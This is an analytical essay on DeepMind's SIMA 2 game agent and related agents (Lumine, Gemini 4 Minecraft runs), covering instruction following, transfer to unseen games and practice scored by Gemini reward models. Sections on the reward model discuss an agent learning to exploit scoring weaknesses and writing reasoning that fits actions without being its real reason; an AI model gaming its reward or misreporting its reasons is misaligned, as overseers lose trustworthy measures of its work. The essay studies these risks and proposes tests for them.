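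These tests also don't measure the abilities that matter most to a player. Recognising a tomato-coloured house, for example, doesn't require competition mathematics. Testing how well SIMA 2 still understands unusual requests or describes a picture would better show whether it kept the parts of Gemini that help with instructions. The French and emoji examples suggest that it kept many of them.

### "Do the opposite of what I tell you"

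SIMA 2 has a short memory, because a longer one would slow it down. For tasks that require more memory or reasoning, DeepMind paired it with a separate Gemini Pro model. Periodically, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video and gives SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language. It also writes a summary of events and receives that summary the next time it runs, so it can still use information from video it saw much earlier.

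In one demonstration, Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 built a campfire from a complicated diagram. In another, they played 21 questions with a user who was thinking of an object in the game, and explored the area to decide what to ask next. Because the two models communicate in plain language, DeepMind can replace Gemini Pro with a newer version that reasons better. A better planner won't help much with catching deer, though, because SIMA 2 would still have to carry out the instructions.

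In one demonstration, a user told the agent, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". The agent then went left when asked to go right, and took out the item with the highest number on the quick-select bar when asked for the one with the lowest. When the user said at the end that it had been nice to play, the agent replied that it hadn't enjoyed playing at all.

Neither the scene nor a habit would make an agent go left on hearing "right", so something in the system, presumably Gemini Pro, must have combined the new instruction with the earlier one. If Gemini Pro turned "go right" into "go left" before passing it on, SIMA 2 only had to follow an ordinary instruction. The SIMA Team says that SIMA 2 alone can generally follow instructions, but often only those that concern the immediate task and not what the user said earlier.

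That is a serious limitation for standing instructions, which should apply until the user cancels them. Many users would want to say "don't attack the villagers" or "leave my house alone" once and have the agent remember it an hour later, even if few want an agent that does the opposite. Hours of play may involve hundreds of summaries, and a rule that drops out of one is probably gone for good. If each summary had a 99% chance of preserving the rule, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 summaries. DeepMind shows a rule surviving a handful of instructions but gives no success rate for longer sessions.

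The reply about not enjoying the game shows another difficulty in deciding what a standing instruction covers. The user had asked for the opposite of what they told the agent to do, and a friendly remark isn't a command. It's also unclear how the user could cancel the rule. If they say "stop doing the opposite", an agent that applies the rule consistently should carry on. A person would realise that the user wanted to stop, and an agent that remembers rules reliably would need the same judgement.

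### Whether the instruction caused the action

In 2024, Google DeepMind published SIMA 1's scores next to those of an agent without language. *SIMA 2* contains no such comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the 65% an agent could achieve through default behaviour on the new tasks. The share is probably smaller than for SIMA 1, because the agent now has to stop at the right moment and switch tasks when told, but that is a guess.

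Such a test would be easier to run now than in 2024, because SIMA 2 receives its instruction as part of a text prompt. DeepMind could give the finished agent the wrong instruction for a task and count how often it completed the original task anyway. Swapping instructions is better than leaving the prompt empty, because an agent with no instruction may wait for one and score low for that reason, which wouldn't show that it depends on language.

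SIMA 2 writes down its reasoning, which provides a kind of evidence that SIMA 1 couldn't. When it writes that the ripe tomato must mean the red house and then walks to the red house, the obvious interpretation, which the SIMA Team shares, is that the reasoning led it there.

That may be correct, but the text can't prove it. The agent learned to write its reasoning largely from the bridge data, in which Gemini Pro added explanations to play that had already happened. The player's real reasons may have been different. The agent learned from these examples to produce text that fits the action, and an explanation for walking to the red house can fit even if it isn't the real reason. Reinforcement learning doesn't obviously correct this, because the reward for reaching the house is the same whatever the agent wrote on the way.

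There is also reason to expect the agent's written reasoning to have some influence on its actions. In the bridge data, Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning to match what the player did, so the reasoning helps predict the action. Training on these examples therefore encourages the agent to act in line with what it has just written. But the agent might still choose the carrot because the scene suggests carrots, write "I'll prepare the carrot", and then act on that text. In that case, the reasoning would affect the action, but the user's instruction would affect neither.

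A tester could check whether the agent's written reasoning steers its actions by pausing it after it writes that it will go to the red house, changing "red" to "blue", and letting it continue. If it still goes to the red house, the sentence had little effect on what it did. If it goes to the blue one, the reasoning does steer it. The tester can then restore the saved game and change the user's instruction instead, to see whether the reasoning changes too.

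## SIMA 2 in games and worlds it had never seen

SIMA 2's reported 65% score comes from games it had trained on. Each test began from a saved game that was new to the agent, but the menus, maps and items were familiar. To see what happens when those change, the SIMA Team excluded two games from both the recordings and the reinforcement learning, then tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in them without any practice.

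One was ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village and has its inhabitants farm or chop wood. It went on sale, unfinished, in June 2024, so there is far less about it online than about older games. The other was Minecraft, where the team used MineDojo, a research benchmark of tasks with written instructions. The team picked 50 fighting, gathering and crafting tasks and set each one in 15 random configurations of the world, called seeds.

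DeepMind left ASKA and Minecraft out of its game training altogether, so they provide a cleaner test than the leave-one-out experiment of 2024, in which the vision models had sometimes trained on images from the held-out game. But ASKA resembles Valheim, which both agents trained on. In each of these Viking survival games, the player gathers resources, crafts tools, builds and fights.

### From two Minecraft tasks to 26

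According to *SIMA 2*, the new agent beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26, including harvesting coal, cobblestone and logs, and fighting zombies, skeletons and spiders. In ASKA, SIMA 1 generally managed only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it.

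The success rates appear only as bars in a chart, but for Minecraft the counts of completed tasks limit what they could be. SIMA 1 would have averaged only 4% even if it had succeeded at its two tasks in every seed. SIMA 2 averaged more than 10%, because it led SIMA 1 by that much, and no more than 52%, because it never completed the other 24 tasks. Presumably a task counted among the 26 if SIMA 2 completed it in just one of 15 seeds, so its average could be well below 52%. If it averaged 13%, for example, it would have failed three times out of four even at those 26 tasks.

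The same calculation isn't possible for ASKA. SIMA 2 initially got a passing score on less than a quarter of a separate set of ASKA tasks, which the team later used for further training.

SIMA 2 can do many more things than SIMA 1 in an unfamiliar game, but not reliably, so a user might have to ask it for coal four times before it succeeds.

SIMA 1's two successes could also have come from default behaviour. Dirt is nearly everywhere in Minecraft, and a spider may well come to the player, so an agent that swings at whatever is in front of it could succeed at both tasks without reading the instructions. Coal is harder to collect by accident. Collecting logs is less convincing evidence of following instructions, since the Minecraft agent described earlier harvested wood in 44% of its attempts with no instruction.

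SIMA 1 had no information about what players usually do in an unfamiliar game. SIMA 2 uses Gemini, which was almost certainly trained on text saying that Minecraft players begin by chopping down trees, so SIMA 2 could bring default behaviour to a game it had never played. MineDojo would suit a paired test, with one instruction to harvest coal and another to fight a zombie, because a seed fixes the world's configuration and both runs could use the same one.

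### People on their first attempt

To find out how hard the tasks are for a newcomer, DeepMind recruited people who had played video games but never Minecraft or ASKA. They received written instructions on the controls and main mechanics, but no help with particular tasks. The team measured only first attempts, because people are no longer really newcomers after two or three tasks. The participants succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

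These low scores make SIMA 2's results look better. The SIMA Team suggests that the agent's initial ability in a new game is approaching a person's, but warns against reading too much into a direct comparison, because the two often failed in different ways. People were more likely to run out of time, while the agents explored badly.

With longer time limits, people's scores would surely rise, as they did in the training games, because a player who runs out of time on the way to the coal would probably get it a minute later. It's much less clear that SIMA 2's scores would rise, since an agent that keeps searching the wrong hillside may not get the coal at all.

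People would also pull ahead on the second and third tasks as they got to know the game, while SIMA 2's network does not change from one task to the next. (DeepMind later trained it further in ASKA, in a separate experiment.) Comparing an agent with a person on a first attempt therefore favors the agent more than almost any later comparison would.

The human samples are small as well. The 19% in Minecraft is three of 16 tasks, and the 32% in ASKA is eight of 25. If each task was attempted once, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 7% to 43% for Minecraft and from 17% to 52% for ASKA. "Approaching a person's first attempt" could then apply to agents with quite different success rates.

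### A campfire that looked different

The announcement, *SIMA 2*, shows SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 attempting the instruction "Find a campfire" in the game ASKA. Only SIMA 2 succeeds, although SIMA 1 had learned to go to campfires in its training games.

The SIMA Team attributes this to SIMA 1's difficulty applying a familiar concept in a new visual setting. This makes sense because SIMA 1 learned its words from recorded play, so training tied "campfire" to how campfires look in those games. If ASKA draws the logs, flames and smoke differently, the vision models may produce features that the rest of the network never learned to connect with the word. Gemini had surely seen campfires in many other styles before its game training.

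SIMA 2's written output fits this account. It wrote that it would start by looking around. When something appeared in the distance, it wrote that this "might be a campfire", went to check, and reported on arrival that it had found one.

But the campfire wasn't in view at the start, so the task also required a search. SIMA 1 had trained mostly on tasks lasting under ten seconds, and it may have failed because it never looked in the right direction or because it forgot where it had already looked. A better vocabulary wouldn't fix either problem. To test recognition alone, a tester could start SIMA 1 a few steps from the campfire, with a tent at the same distance, and ask for each in turn.

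SIMA 2's ability to recognise familiar things in a new style also has limits. It could use some of the menus in these games by reading the words on the buttons, but it struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which works quite differently from those in the training games. It also had to learn through later practice to recognise ASKA's rain collector, whose appearance is harder to predict than a campfire's.

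### Cleaning up a planet, one instruction at a time

The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in two kinds of world without measuring success rates. The first was The Gunk, an adventure game about a scavenger who cleans black and red sludge off a planet with a handheld suction device. None of the training games has such a device. The Gunk also looks much darker than those games, and it tells a story in seven chapters instead of letting the player roam.

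A person gave SIMA 2 instructions along the way, and the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, up to a checkpoint called Campsite. It scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of sludge. The team stopped at Campsite but thinks the agent could probably have gone further.

When the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" appeared on the screen, SIMA 2 inferred that it had to hold down the left mouse button to use the suction device. The zero-shot agents of 2024 often lacked this kind of game-specific information, but here it was on the screen and SIMA 2 could read it. Many games teach their controls this way, so the ability to read on-screen prompts could help in a lot of them.

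The demonstration is a weak test of whether the agent can play The Gunk. The person decided what to do next, which is a large part of playing an adventure game. *SIMA 2* does not report the number of failed attempts or repeated instructions.

It's also a poor test of whether an agent follows instructions. The opening of a story-driven game typically offers one way forward, and on-screen prompts direct the player along it. Someone watching the screen could often guess the next instruction, so an agent that ignored the person and followed the prompts might also have made some progress.

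### Photorealistic worlds made to order

Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, generated the second kind of world. It turns a text description or a starting image into a 3D world that a user can move around in with a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team used it to generate photorealistic cities and landscapes, then asked SIMA 2 to go to particular things in them. SIMA 2 did this successfully across a wide range of scenes.

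These places were new, since they didn't exist until Genie generated them. SIMA 2 had learned to act only in video games and research environments, which don't look like photographs. But Gemini had learned from a huge number of images before its game training, so a realistic street may be easier for it to recognise than Minecraft's blocky trees. The skill SIMA 2 brought from the games was mostly walking towards things, which works the same way in Genie's worlds.

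In the demonstration, SIMA 2 combines recognising realistic objects with steering through a 3D scene, two abilities it learned separately. This is encouraging because its training included no recordings of people playing in photorealistic worlds. However, the demonstration covers little besides navigation, and the team published no success rate for these first attempts.

The SIMA Team sees it as a proof of concept for more realistic settings and perhaps, eventually, for robots. Julian Togelius is open-minded about that, according to NYU, but says "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". Genie's worlds resemble the real one only in appearance. The agent still moves by pressing keys and has no arm to control.

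### Gemini, or more games?

Google DeepMind credits Gemini with the improvement in unfamiliar games. That is plausible, but again, no published experiment separates Gemini's contribution from the other changes, such as the extra games and reinforcement learning.

The SIMA Team suspects that SIMA 1 did badly in Minecraft because the game looks abstract and many tasks need specialised knowledge. Gemini would help with both. Players have written an enormous amount about Minecraft, including which tool mines which block, and Gemini's training data surely included some of it. The announcement describes SIMA 2 succeeding "in a game it has never seen before", but this is true only in the sense that SIMA 2 had not played it. The technical report more carefully presents Minecraft as a test of how far SIMA 2 can rely on Gemini's existing knowledge of the game's visuals and terminology.

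ASKA helps separate the effect of knowing a particular game from that of more general knowledge. Gemini's training data could have included little about the game, yet SIMA 2 again beat SIMA 1 by over ten points. If facts about the particular game were the main cause of the improvement, one might expect a much larger gain in Minecraft than in ASKA, although the comparison is imprecise because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty. General knowledge, such as what a campfire looks like, would help in both games, as would better aim from more practice in Valheim.

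The wording of the instructions could also matter. The announcement gives "mining" in one game and "harvesting" in another as an example of a concept SIMA 2 can transfer. If MineDojo's instructions used verbs that were rare in SIMA 1's annotations, SIMA 1 may have failed some tasks it could have done had they been worded differently. Rewording the instructions and running SIMA 1 again would be an easy way to test this.

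Even with better experiments, it might not be possible to assign each cause a separate share of the gain, because an agent has to both recognise what to do and do it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that success requires both and that the two are independent. The old agent recognises what to do 20% of the time and carries it out 40% of the time, while a new agent manages 70% at each.

| | Old acting skill (40%) | New acting skill (70%) |
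|---|---|---|
| Old recognition (20%) | 8% | 14% |
| New recognition (70%) | 28% | 49% |

Better recognition alone adds 20 points and better acting alone adds 6, but together they add 41, which is 15 more than the sum of the separate gains. Something similar probably applies to SIMA 2. Gemini without game training failed almost completely in the training games, so its knowledge was of little use until it could act. SIMA 1 could act, but in ASKA it often seemed unable to identify what to act on.

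One could fill in this table with real results by training Gemini and SIMA 1's networks separately on one game and on all ten, then testing the four resulting agents in ASKA. Testing SIMA 2 in a copy of Minecraft with new textures, names and crafting recipes would show how much it depends on having read about the original. If its score fell to SIMA 1's level, it would be an overstatement to call its performance in the ordinary game "generalisation".

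### Do games simply share their controls?

A sceptic could say that transfer between games is unsurprising because most 3D computer games have similar controls, so an agent that has learned them in ten games can use them in an eleventh. On this view, SIMA 2 has learned one set of controls very well and would fail in an unusual game.

A good deal of evidence supports this. The zero-shot agents of 2024 were best at walking, turning and picking things up, and SIMA 1 could do the same kinds of things in ASKA. SIMA 2 mostly walked around in Genie 3's worlds, which are photorealistic but also controlled with a keyboard and mouse. None of the published tests used an unusual control scheme.

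But SIMA 1 had learned the usual controls too, and it did far worse than SIMA 2 in the same two games. The sceptic's explanation can account for some of what both agents could do, but it doesn't easily explain why SIMA 2 did so much better. It also doesn't explain how SIMA 2 chose the right button in a new menu, or why it went to the campfire.

Shared controls haven't made transfer easy in the past, either. Atari games all use the same joystick and button, yet agents that learned to play them from scratch typically did badly when the game changed even slightly. According to NYU, Togelius called SIMA 2 an interesting result partly because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded.

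Familiar controls probably make the rest possible. SIMA 2 can use what Gemini knows about campfires because it doesn't also have to learn how to walk. Relying on familiar controls would still be a limit, and it would matter to a studio whose game has an unusual control scheme.

DeepMind could easily test this by changing the software that converts SIMA 2's text into key presses so that some keys are swapped. It would run the ASKA tasks three times: with the usual keys, with swapped keys, and with swapped keys plus a sentence telling the agent about the change. If that sentence restored most of the score, the agent would have learned something more flexible than a habit. People should take the same test for comparison, since most players would also make some mistakes with swapped keys.

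### Beating Minecraft without looking at it

The four Gemini 4 agents that killed the Ender Dragon in October 2026 went much further in Minecraft than SIMA 2 had. But they faced a different problem, so their success doesn't show that SIMA 2's difficulties there are out of date.

These agents never saw the game's screen, and instead wrote short programs for the Mineflayer library and read the text that came back. A program could, for instance, walk to given coordinates and mine every iron ore within 16 blocks. SIMA 2 would have to find the ore on the screen, but Mineflayer supplies the name and position of every block, so a program only has to look up the name. The lookup also finds blocks behind solid rock, which no human player can see, and Mineflayer gave the agents the dragon's internal state as well. A plugin planned their routes around obstacles.

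The agents also didn't have to react moment by moment. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, its agent was reading results, thinking or writing the next program. An agent at the keyboard has to turn, aim and click by itself at the same time.

The run also provides little evidence about how well the agents follow instructions. Killing the dragon is the usual way to finish Minecraft, so the instruction matched what many players would already aim for. The agents pursued only that goal throughout. Testing whether they follow instructions that go against habit would require a more unusual request, such as building a village and leaving the dragon alone.

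Faldor and colleagues write that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, "remains much harder". They add that Gemini 4 already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the run doesn't test whether it can play a game it has never seen. The game was on its Easy setting, and they describe only their first run. Other projects had also recently killed the dragon, including a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools.

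The run does show how much a language model can do in Minecraft once something else handles seeing and steering. One agent threw two Eyes of Ender, which fly towards the underground stronghold that holds the portal to the dragon. It measured their paths from two different places, calculated where they crossed, and came within 43 metres of the portal room. The team later worked out that ten crystals were healing the dragon, and climbed pillars of dirt to destroy them.

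A model that can do this already knows about pickaxes, so ignorance of them wouldn't explain a failure to collect coal. SIMA 2 runs on a smaller and older Gemini, so it may know less. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the remaining difficulty in Minecraft lies in finding things on the screen and acting on them in time. Running Gemini 4 on the same 50 MineDojo tasks, first through Mineflayer and then with only the screen, keyboard and mouse, would show how much of the difficulty comes from this.

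## SIMA 2 learning from tasks and scores set by another model

When SIMA 2 first played ASKA, it couldn't recognise a rain collector, and nothing in its training games would have helped. DeepMind let the agent practise in ASKA instead of training it on recordings of people playing the game. It used other Gemini models to set tasks and score the agent's attempts, which people and hand-written programs had done in the training games.

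Practice requires a supply of tasks and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. In SIMA 2's earlier reinforcement learning, people suggested most of the tasks, and programs checked the results. A program can check "open the map" because opening the map puts text on the screen. But somebody has to write each check, and it's hard to write one for "go closer to the rain collector".

### One model sets the task, another scores it

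The first Gemini model, the task setter, receives the current state of the game and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out. If there are bushes nearby, the instruction might be to gather berries. SIMA 2 attempts the task. Another Gemini model, the reward model, rates the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as success. DeepMind trains the agent on the scored attempts and has the new version attempt more tasks. *SIMA 2* doesn't specify how the scores are used in training. In the simplest version, the agent would imitate its own successful attempts and ignore the rest.

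The task setter runs alongside the game, so it can change the task while the agent is playing. It can also receive the agent's recent scores and set more of the kinds of task the agent scored poorly on. The most useful tasks are probably those the agent completes some of the time. If the agent never manages to gather berries, it has no success to learn from, and if it always does, more practice adds little.

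The score covers whether the agent completes the task and its "directedness", which means avoiding unnecessary actions. An agent that picks up every stick on its way to the berries should get a lower score than one that goes straight to them. The human judges of SIMA 1 applied a similar rule.

The reward model's prompt includes the scoring rules. The SIMA Team had people choose the better attempt in each pair. It then adjusted the prompt to make the scores match these choices on a small dataset.

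Such comparisons can check whether the scores rank videos correctly, but not whether 50 is the right threshold for success. If people prefer video A to video B, scores of 45 and 30 match that preference, and so do scores of 75 and 60, even though the first pair counts as two failures and the second as two successes. The team also collected yes-or-no ratings of success, which could be used to check the threshold, but *SIMA 2* doesn't report such a check. It also doesn't report how often the scores matched people's judgments.

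### From a quarter of the tasks to all of them

DeepMind first tried the loop without the task setter, on a fixed set of ASKA tasks chosen by people. The tasks included gathering berries, going to sleep in the shelter, extinguishing the campfire, going near the raw food silo and opening the menu of the workshop hut. For comparison, the team recorded people with at least several hours of ASKA experience doing the same tasks.

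SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than the experienced players' average.

This is a big improvement for an agent that had no recordings of people playing ASKA to learn from. The published examples also show it doing things it couldn't do before, such as finding the rain collector and putting out the fire. But the scores come from the same reward model used to train the agent. If that model has a weakness, such as passing any attempt that ends with the right menu half open, the agent will tend to learn to exploit it, and the score will rise whether or not the agent has learned the task.

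The comparison with people is also uneven because the agent had repeatedly practised the tasks in the test, while the players had hours of experience with the game. The players may also have lost points for directedness. In No Man's Sky, experienced players often lost marks for opening a menu they didn't need, and ASKA players may well have similar habits. The agent could therefore score higher on average by taking fewer unnecessary actions, even if the players were better at the game.

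A passing score on every task doesn't mean every attempt succeeds. If each task's score is an average over several attempts, an agent that scores 100 on half of them and 10 on the other half gets 55, which is a pass.

DeepMind already had a way to measure progress without the reward model. Its zero-shot tests in ASKA used programs that looked for text on the screen, and the team could have run the practised agent on those tests, but *SIMA 2* reports no such result. People could also have rated the final attempts without knowing the reward model's scores, which would have taken little work for such a small set of tasks.

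### A shelter within an hour

In the second ASKA experiment, the task setter chose what SIMA 2 practised. The team prompted it to concentrate on gathering, crafting, menus and building, because a player needs these to progress in the game. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's unusual crafting menu, so the task setter gave the agent more crafting tasks, and it eventually learned to use the menu.

The team then tested the agent outside the training loop, with a person instructing it through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must gather and craft before building others. After its practice, the agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

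The shelter is better evidence of learning than the reward model's scores, because it exists in the game regardless of how the model rates the agent. An agent that had only learned to get high scores from the model would have ended the hour with nothing built. The shelter also shows that, over a longer stretch of play, an agent can combine skills it practised on many short tasks.

The person still did the planning, as in The Gunk, and *SIMA 2* doesn't report how many attempts the team made or how often the person had to repeat an instruction. The test is also weak evidence that the agent follows instructions, because ASKA players normally build a shelter anyway. An agent that had only become good at the usual way of playing would have an advantage on almost every instruction.

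### Several instructions in the same clearing

Practice gives DeepMind a way to weaken the agent's default behaviour that recordings don't offer. In a recording, a player standing in a clearing does one thing there. A task setter can start the agent in that clearing three times and ask for berries, then sticks, then a visit to the rain collector. An agent that always gathers berries would fail two of the three tasks. Changing the task midway could also help, because the agent can't guess the new task from what it was already doing.

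How much this helps depends on which tasks the task setter proposes. If it is shown a clearing full of berries and prompted for an achievable task, it will probably propose gathering berries. If it does so nine times in ten, the instruction is as predictable as in the 90/10 kitchen, and the agent can again do well by habit. *SIMA 2* doesn't report how varied the instructions were within a scene. DeepMind could change the prompt to request several tasks for each saved state, including one that players rarely do there.

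The fixed set has the same weakness. If "extinguish the campfire" is the only task the agent ever practises at a campfire, it may learn to put out every campfire it comes to, even when the user wants to sit by the fire. Putting out a fire that players would normally keep burning would then not be good evidence that the agent had followed the instruction. Testing the agent beside a fire with both that instruction and "stand next to the campfire" would show whether this had happened.

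### The instruction means what the reward model rewards

Even with varied tasks, the agent only learns to do what gets a high score. "Gather the berries" could mean taking a few berries or picking every berry. If the reward model passes an attempt that gathers one berry, the agent will learn that one is enough. Someone writing a checking program also has to decide what counts as success, but anyone can read the program and find the rule. A language model's rule is partly implicit and may change from one video to the next.

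Mistakes about objects are more serious. Suppose the agent is told to go to the rain collector and does so in 10% of attempts, goes to the workshop hut in 40%, and reaches neither in 50%. If the reward model mistakes the hut for a rain collector, it passes half of the attempts, and 80% of those ended at the hut. An agent that perfectly imitated its passing attempts would then go to the hut 80% of the time and to the rain collector 20%. Its measured success would rise from 50% to 100%, but its real success only from 10% to 20%.

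In this case, the agent would have learned exactly what the training rewarded, but the reward would be wrong, so more varied instructions wouldn't help. This differs from the goal misgeneralization in the kitchen, where the training could be correct and still leave open what the agent should do.

Scoring errors are a particular worry when the agent and its judge are both Gemini models, because they may make the same mistakes. If both mistake a hut for a rain collector, the agent will walk to the hut, write that it has found the rain collector, and get full marks.

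### How accurate does the judge have to be?

Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones, but they can still spoil the early stages of practice. Suppose the reward model is right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures, which is about as accurate as a single human rater was in DeepMind's 2022 study of Playhouse. If the agent succeeds at rate p and the judge has accuracy a, the share of passing attempts that really succeeded is

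pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

| Agent's real success rate | Passes per 100 attempts | Real successes among the passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 50% |
| 30% | 34 | 79% |
| 60% | 58 | 93% |

When the agent succeeds in only 10% of its attempts, half of the attempts selected for it to learn from are actually failures. Success rates are this low for new skills, which practice is meant to teach. The agent can still learn, because real successes resemble one another and random failures mostly don't, but it needs more attempts. Scoring mistakes can also cause the task setter to move on from a skill such as crafting before the agent has mastered it.

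The models available for this job have improved since 2025. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a benchmark of spatial problems in 3D environments, and outperformed every other frontier model. Rao also lists labelling past attempts and estimating progress through a task as uses for the model, and both are close to what SIMA's reward model does. A progress estimate at each moment could be more useful than one score for the whole video, because it could show when the agent went wrong, such as after it had walked to the right bush.

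The ERQA score is indirect evidence, though. A model may solve a spatial problem in a picture and still miss the moment in a video when an agent picks up a stick instead of a berry. The score also doesn't show how well the model judges an agent that has learned from its scores for many rounds, whose videos may look quite different from those the team used to calibrate the model. To measure reliability for SIMA, people would have to rate a random sample of attempts from each round, with more drawn from the high-scoring ones.

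A judge for SIMA could use two models, one to describe what the agent did without seeing the instruction and another to compare that description with the instruction. The first model then couldn't call a hut a rain collector just because the instruction mentioned one, although it could still confuse the two for other reasons. The idea is suggested by one of Rao's examples, where the prompt splits checking in a similar way. Before a four-legged robot drops a can into a pedal bin, one agent checks where the robot's foot is and another checks where its hand is.

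### Practising in cities, testing in the countryside

The agent only meets the kinds of places and objects that ASKA contains, however long it practises there. Genie 3 can generate quite different places from a description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe an early trial in which the Genie team gave a SIMA agent several goals in each generated world. Genie received the agent's movements but not its goal. This matters for a fair test, because a generator that received the goal might well place the object the agent was looking for nearby.

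For the practice experiment in *SIMA 2*, DeepMind trained the agent in urban scenes and tested it in natural ones. In most tasks, the agent had to go to something, such as a lollipop in a candy store during training or a red mushroom during the test. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. In the natural scenes, the practised agent beat the original on most tasks.

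The natural scenes are a stronger test of transfer than the fixed set in ASKA because the agent hadn't practised the tasks in those scenes or seen the places, so it can't have memorised the way to the mushroom. But there was no counterpart to the shelter. The same kind of reward model scored both halves of the experiment, so a habit that it overrates in cities would also raise the scores in forests.

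The agent may also have learned a general skill, such as walking in a straight line and stopping when it arrives. Because the score includes directedness, that skill alone could add points in any world, so the gains don't establish that the agent got better at telling a mushroom from a flower. A 25-point gain in score is also different from a 25-percentage-point gain in success rate. It could take a task from 20 to 45, which is still a failure, or from 40 to 65, which turns a failure into a success.

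Genie would be convenient for a paired test because it can start a world from a given image. A tester could use a picture with a red mushroom on the left and a yellow flower on the right, and ask the agent for each in a separate run. Both objects would have to be in the picture, because Genie might generate different things outside it on the second run.

Generated worlds are less useful for learning to craft or build. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, agents in Genie 3 had a limited range of actions, and text was often legible only if the world's description included it. An agent therefore can't learn to use a crafting menu in these worlds. The worlds also lasted only a few minutes.

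### What Genie 4 could add

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a real-time simulation with sound, advanced physics, natural human movement and steering by Gemini models. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. Gangwar mentions no agent trained in Genie 4, so the discussion below covers what the new features would make possible.

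Two minutes is enough for about a dozen of SIMA 1's ten-second tasks, or for a short search in which the agent must return to its starting point, but it is far less than the hour SIMA 2 took to build its shelter. Sound wouldn't help the current SIMA 2, which receives only images and text. People who move naturally and respond to their surroundings would be more useful, because an agent could then practise carrying out instructions, such as to follow a particular person through a crowd.

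Users can also add people or objects to a Genie 4 scene while it's running. Genie 3 had a version of this feature, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggested using it to teach agents to handle unexpected situations. For instruction following, a task setter could add a second building next to the one the agent always walks to, then tell the agent which one to go to. The agent would then have a choice in a scene that had offered only one obvious thing to do.

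Gangwar describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a prompt into smaller steps, observes the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and keeps events on track. If DeepMind used this steering in training and the prompt included the agent's task, Gemini might steer the world towards completing the task, and the agent could find the lollipop without looking for it. The SIMA trial with Genie 3 didn't have this problem because Genie 3 never received the goal. Training with Genie 4 would require keeping the agent's instruction from Gemini.

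## Lumine, Game-TARS and NitroGen: transfer with one game, many games and no instructions

DeepMind tested its specialist agents only in the environments they were trained on, and every agent it tested in a new game had trained on many. So the SIMA results can't show whether an agent needs to train on many games before its skills carry over to a new one. Three agents from late 2025 help answer this question. ByteDance trained Lumine to act in a single game and Game-TARS in about 500. NVIDIA trained NitroGen on more than 1,000 games but gave it no instructions.

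### One game, then three others

ByteDance's *Lumine* (2025), dated the same day as the SIMA 2 announcement, describes an agent for Genshin Impact, an open-world fantasy role-playing game. ByteDance built the agent from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model. Like SIMA, the agent watches the screen and uses the keyboard and mouse while the game keeps running. Contractors recorded 2,424 hours of play for it, all in Mondstadt, the game's first nation.

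The model first learned to predict players' actions from 1,731 hours of filtered recordings, nearly all without text. It then trained on 200 hours with instructions, and finally on 15 hours that people had annotated with the player's thoughts.

ByteDance ran the finished agent in three other games without further training or any change to its prompt. In Wuthering Waves, it completed the first two story missions in 107 minutes, while people new to the game averaged 101. In Honkai: Star Rail, it finished the first chapter and reached the second in 7 hours, compared with 4.7 hours for newcomers. In Black Myth: Wukong, it could walk and fight a little but couldn't complete longer tasks.

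An agent doesn't need to train in many games to be useful in another one. Prior knowledge of Wuthering Waves probably doesn't explain the transfer, because the game came out after Qwen2-VL's knowledge cutoff. But Genshin Impact contains fighting, climbing, puzzles, menus and conversations, so training in that one game still involves a lot of variety.

Lumine also did worse the less a game resembled Genshin Impact. Wuthering Waves has similar controls and combat, but Star Rail has turn-based fights and no jumping, and Lumine kept trying to jump across gaps there. It got through the fights partly because some of the keys it usually pressed also did something useful in Star Rail. It beat the last boss only after losing several times and lowering the difficulty. *Odysseus* (2026) also reports transfer between closely related games, describing an agent that practised on five levels of Super Mario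 Land and showed signs of transfer to Super Mario Bros.

None of this tests whether Lumine does what a user asks. Its only instruction in the long missions was "Complete the main storyline mission", which its own written reasoning then replaced. These games show players where to go next, often with a marker on the screen, so an agent can make a lot of progress by walking to the marker. Lumine follows markers too closely. In Star Rail, it often returned to the same invisible wall because the marker was on the other side.

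### Instructions for the moments when habit fails

The evidence on instruction following comes from Genshin Impact itself. After the first stage, the model readily picked up nearby objects, talked to characters and attacked enemies. It struggled when it had to stop what it was doing and do something else, such as walk to a particular place. *Lumine* calls this default behaviour "behavioral inertia".

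ByteDance addressed this by looking for moments when a player switched activities. People labelled 165 hours of play with 38 kinds of activity, and a classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote instructions for four-second clips around the switches. This is a clever choice because the history before a switch doesn't reveal the next goal. The 200 hours of instruction data are only about an eighth of the amount used in the first stage.

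On simple tasks, the model trained this way succeeded more than 80% of the time in all four categories, a relative gain of 61% over the first-stage model. The first-stage model must therefore have succeeded about half the time, although it had seen very little instruction data. The gain was only 23% for collecting items. These lay on the ground in plain view, so an agent that picks up whatever is nearby will often pass. Success in combat tasks doubled, partly because the first-stage model tended to walk on without opening the chest that the task required it to open after the fight.

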